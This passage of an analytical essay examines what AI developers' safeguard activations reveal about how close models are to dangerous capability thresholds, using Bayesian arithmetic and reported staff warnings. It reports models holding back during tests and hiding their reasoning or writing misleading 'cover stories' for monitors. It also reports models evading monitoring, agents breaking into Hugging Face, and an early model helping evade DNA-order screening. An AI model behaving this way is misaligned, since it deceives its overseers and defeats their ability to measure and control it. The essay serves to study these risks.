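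Harder tests can tell the two situations apart. Google's ruled out critical hacking ability in Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's showed that Astra was above the threshold. Biology has no test that is both hard enough and quick enough, which is a large part of why Anthropic ended up in its "zone of ambiguity".

Better tests of the model are not always enough, because developers are also unsure where D is. Stelling and colleagues found few measurable conditions in the companies' thresholds, and Anthropic has said that it doesn't know enough about what a state weapons programme needs. If the errors in c and D are independent, the combined uncertainty is

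σ = √(σ_c² + σ_D²).

Suppose σ_c is 6 and σ_D is 8. The combined σ is 10, and the certifiable gap is again zero. A perfect test of the model would reduce σ_c to zero but leave σ at 8, so the certifiable gap would be only 20 − 16 = 4 points. To certify a larger gap, the developer would have to study attackers and weapons rather than the model.

The rule also assumes that c is right on average. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that more capable models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use. If a model holds back during a test, c is too low, and the developer may not know to widen σ. For example, if a model's true capability is 103 but it scores 88, and σ = 5, the total is 98 and the developer clears it. thezvi suspects that something like this happened in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests, because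 the outside testers disagreed and some of the model's answers looked evasive. Testers who use different tasks can easily disagree even when a model doesn't hold back, so this evidence is a reason to investigate but doesn't yet show that the model held back.

### How much an activation should change an estimate

Activating safeguards is stronger evidence that a model is near the threshold if developers seldom activate them for models far from it. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates.

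Suppose that, before any announcement, there is a 30% chance that a model is near the threshold, and that the developer would activate the safeguards for 90% of such models. If f is the share of distant models for which it would also activate them, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model is near the threshold after an activation:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f).

| Share of distant models that trigger safeguards, f | Chance that the model is near, after an activation | Chance that the model is near, if the developer tests and does not activate |
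|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

Activating the safeguards is quite alarming in the top row, but in the middle row it raises the estimate only from 30% to 44%. In the bottom row, the developer activates the safeguards equally often in both cases, so outsiders learn nothing from the decision.

The published reasons give some idea of which row fits. Anthropic had chosen the protections before it tested Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5 mainly to prepare for later models. Both would have applied safeguards to a fairly wide range of models, so f was probably high. It was probably lower for Astra, because OpenAI had described the GPT-5.6 models a little earlier as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity and still kept them below Critical. It also treated them as High in cybersecurity and biology but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI probably would not have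 drawn these distinctions if it activated safeguards whenever it felt uneasy.

The four biological announcements in the summer of 2025 are weaker evidence together than four independent announcements would be. With f at 50%, each activation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so four independent activations would raise the chance that leading models of that generation were near the threshold from 30% to about 82%. But two of the announcements came from OpenAI, and the developers relied on overlapping tests. Ho and Berg list SecureBio's virology questions among the three published biological benchmarks that companies used most. If those questions exaggerate how much a model can help an attacker, several developers will make the same error.

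All these percentages concern the margin of one generation of models, not the gap between useful and dangerous AI.

### Explanations that do not require a narrower gap

Much of the doubt in biology comes from saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and most of the published sets had saturated quickly. They argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. Some questions are also artificial. For example, some are about errors that testers have put into public protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

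However, tests saturate because models improve. When a model passes a test that its predecessors failed, testers become less certain how far its ability extends, but they also have good reason to raise their estimate of c. Ho and Berg themselves think that beating experts on the virology questions makes the danger especially credible, because those questions are hard and draw on practical experience. So tests can saturate while the margin shrinks. And saturation can't explain the outcome with Astra, because OpenAI still had harder tests for it.

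Cautious thresholds are another possible explanation. Stelling and colleagues recommend that thresholds include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. A developer that follows this advice will sometimes, by design, restrict models well short of causing serious harm. But a constant amount of caution can't explain why the developer clears one model and restricts the next. The model, the tests or the threshold must have changed.

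Sometimes the threshold itself changed. Google revised its definition between the alert for Deep Think and the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic revised its AI research threshold repeatedly in 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from reasonable adaptation when a company publishes no log of its changes. Counts of safeguard activations over time therefore partly reflect changes in policy.

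Safeguards are also easier to apply once they exist. OpenAI, for example, could give GPT-5 the same kind of safeguards it had just introduced for ChatGPT agent. A developer with a working filter can easily switch it on in response to a weak suspicion, which raises f and makes the activation less informative.

Having safeguards ready can't be the whole explanation, because developers did not use them on every model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 protections on the same day it introduced them for Opus 4. OpenAI's existing security was not good enough for Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even while a Critical model is being developed, so this classification added requirements and is unlikely to have been chosen for convenience.

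Some critics think the warnings are a form of publicity. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismisses warnings by company staff as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and claims in its headline that the insiders "want everyone leashed". It offers no evidence of a commercial motive, but the suspicion isn't absurd, because telling customers that a product is almost too powerful to sell also praises it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar accusation, calling some of his rivals' talk about human control "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Standard.

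The safeguards have commercial costs. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its refusals stricter for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work it permits. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning without making its product less useful. Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that the shares fell below their public offering price on the day news of staff fears came out, but share prices fall for many reasons, and this drop came before the market had formally opened.

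Independent tests are the best check on exaggeration. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular found that the models had become much more capable, so publicity is a poor explanation for OpenAI's concern about Astra. Outsiders have less evidence in biology, where testers disagree and most of the decisive evidence is confidential. Suspecting exaggeration is more reasonable there, though weak evidence of danger doesn't show that a developer raised the concern as marketing.

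### The incentive to report less danger

A developer may also under-report dangerous abilities, or test for them too little, to avoid the resulting delays and restrictions, as Ho and Berg point out. They noticed that the biological section of OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those in its reports on o1 and o3-mini. The shorter section doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, but it gives readers less chance to notice a problem.

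Under-reporting can make a developer's silence much less reassuring without weakening the evidence from an activation. Suppose a developer would activate safeguards for 90% of the models near the threshold and 50% of the distant ones, but suppresses half of its warnings regardless of how serious they are. The two rates fall to 45% and 25%. Their ratio is still 1.8, so an activation still raises the estimate that the model is near the threshold from 30% to 44%. Without an activation, however, the estimate is now 24% instead of 8%. If a developer does no tests, its silence leaves the estimate at 30%.

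Competition could make it even less reassuring when developers don't activate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. Under such a policy, a developer can decide that its model adds little danger because a rival already sells a similar one. Developers would then activate safeguards less often while their models became more dangerous.

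Ho and Berg would put more trust in outside testers, although outside testers may not get the newest models before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public release, in several versions, including one without biological safeguards. It found that, with the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Without the outside test, readers of OpenAI's report might never have learned that the model's own refusals had been so weak.

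### The staff warnings of November 2026

Much of the alarm late in 2026 came from people inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, said that recent models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

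The sources disagree about what should follow. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders only narrower products. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

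These accounts deserve some weight because the sources are close to evidence that outsiders can't see, and because there are many of them at two competing companies. Parts of their accounts also match published results. thezvi quotes OpenAI acknowledging that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

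But this testimony can't replace measurement. Mills gives no test results and does not say which models her sources had in mind or how many of their colleagues disagree. Worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so two dozen could come forward even if most of the staff were calm. The number of articles on the subject doesn't strengthen the evidence either, since IBTimes UK, Business Standard and Freedom Bunker all relied on Axios. IBTimes UK also cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that people he knew at AI laboratories had begun to change their attitudes in June, as models became more persistent. That is a separate observation, but it comes only from one person's acquaintances.

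Mills describes a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. This is different from the gap between useful and dangerous AI, D − U, so her gap can widen while D − U narrows. With safeguards worth s points, a model's protected margin is (D + s) − c. If c rises by 20 points while s rises by 5, the protected margin falls by 15. Control has then fallen behind capability, as the sources describe, but D − U has not changed.

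The sources' examples fit this reading. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open for more than 150 years. If the proof is correct, the model is far more capable than a company would need for ordinary research, and it could be beyond the danger threshold whether the distance between U and D is large or small.

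Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers. But the staff worried mainly that models would deceive their supervisors and escape control, and the models are already running inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Outside researchers may soon be able to test some of these claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months, and will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.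 The last question bears directly on the "cover story" claim.

thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
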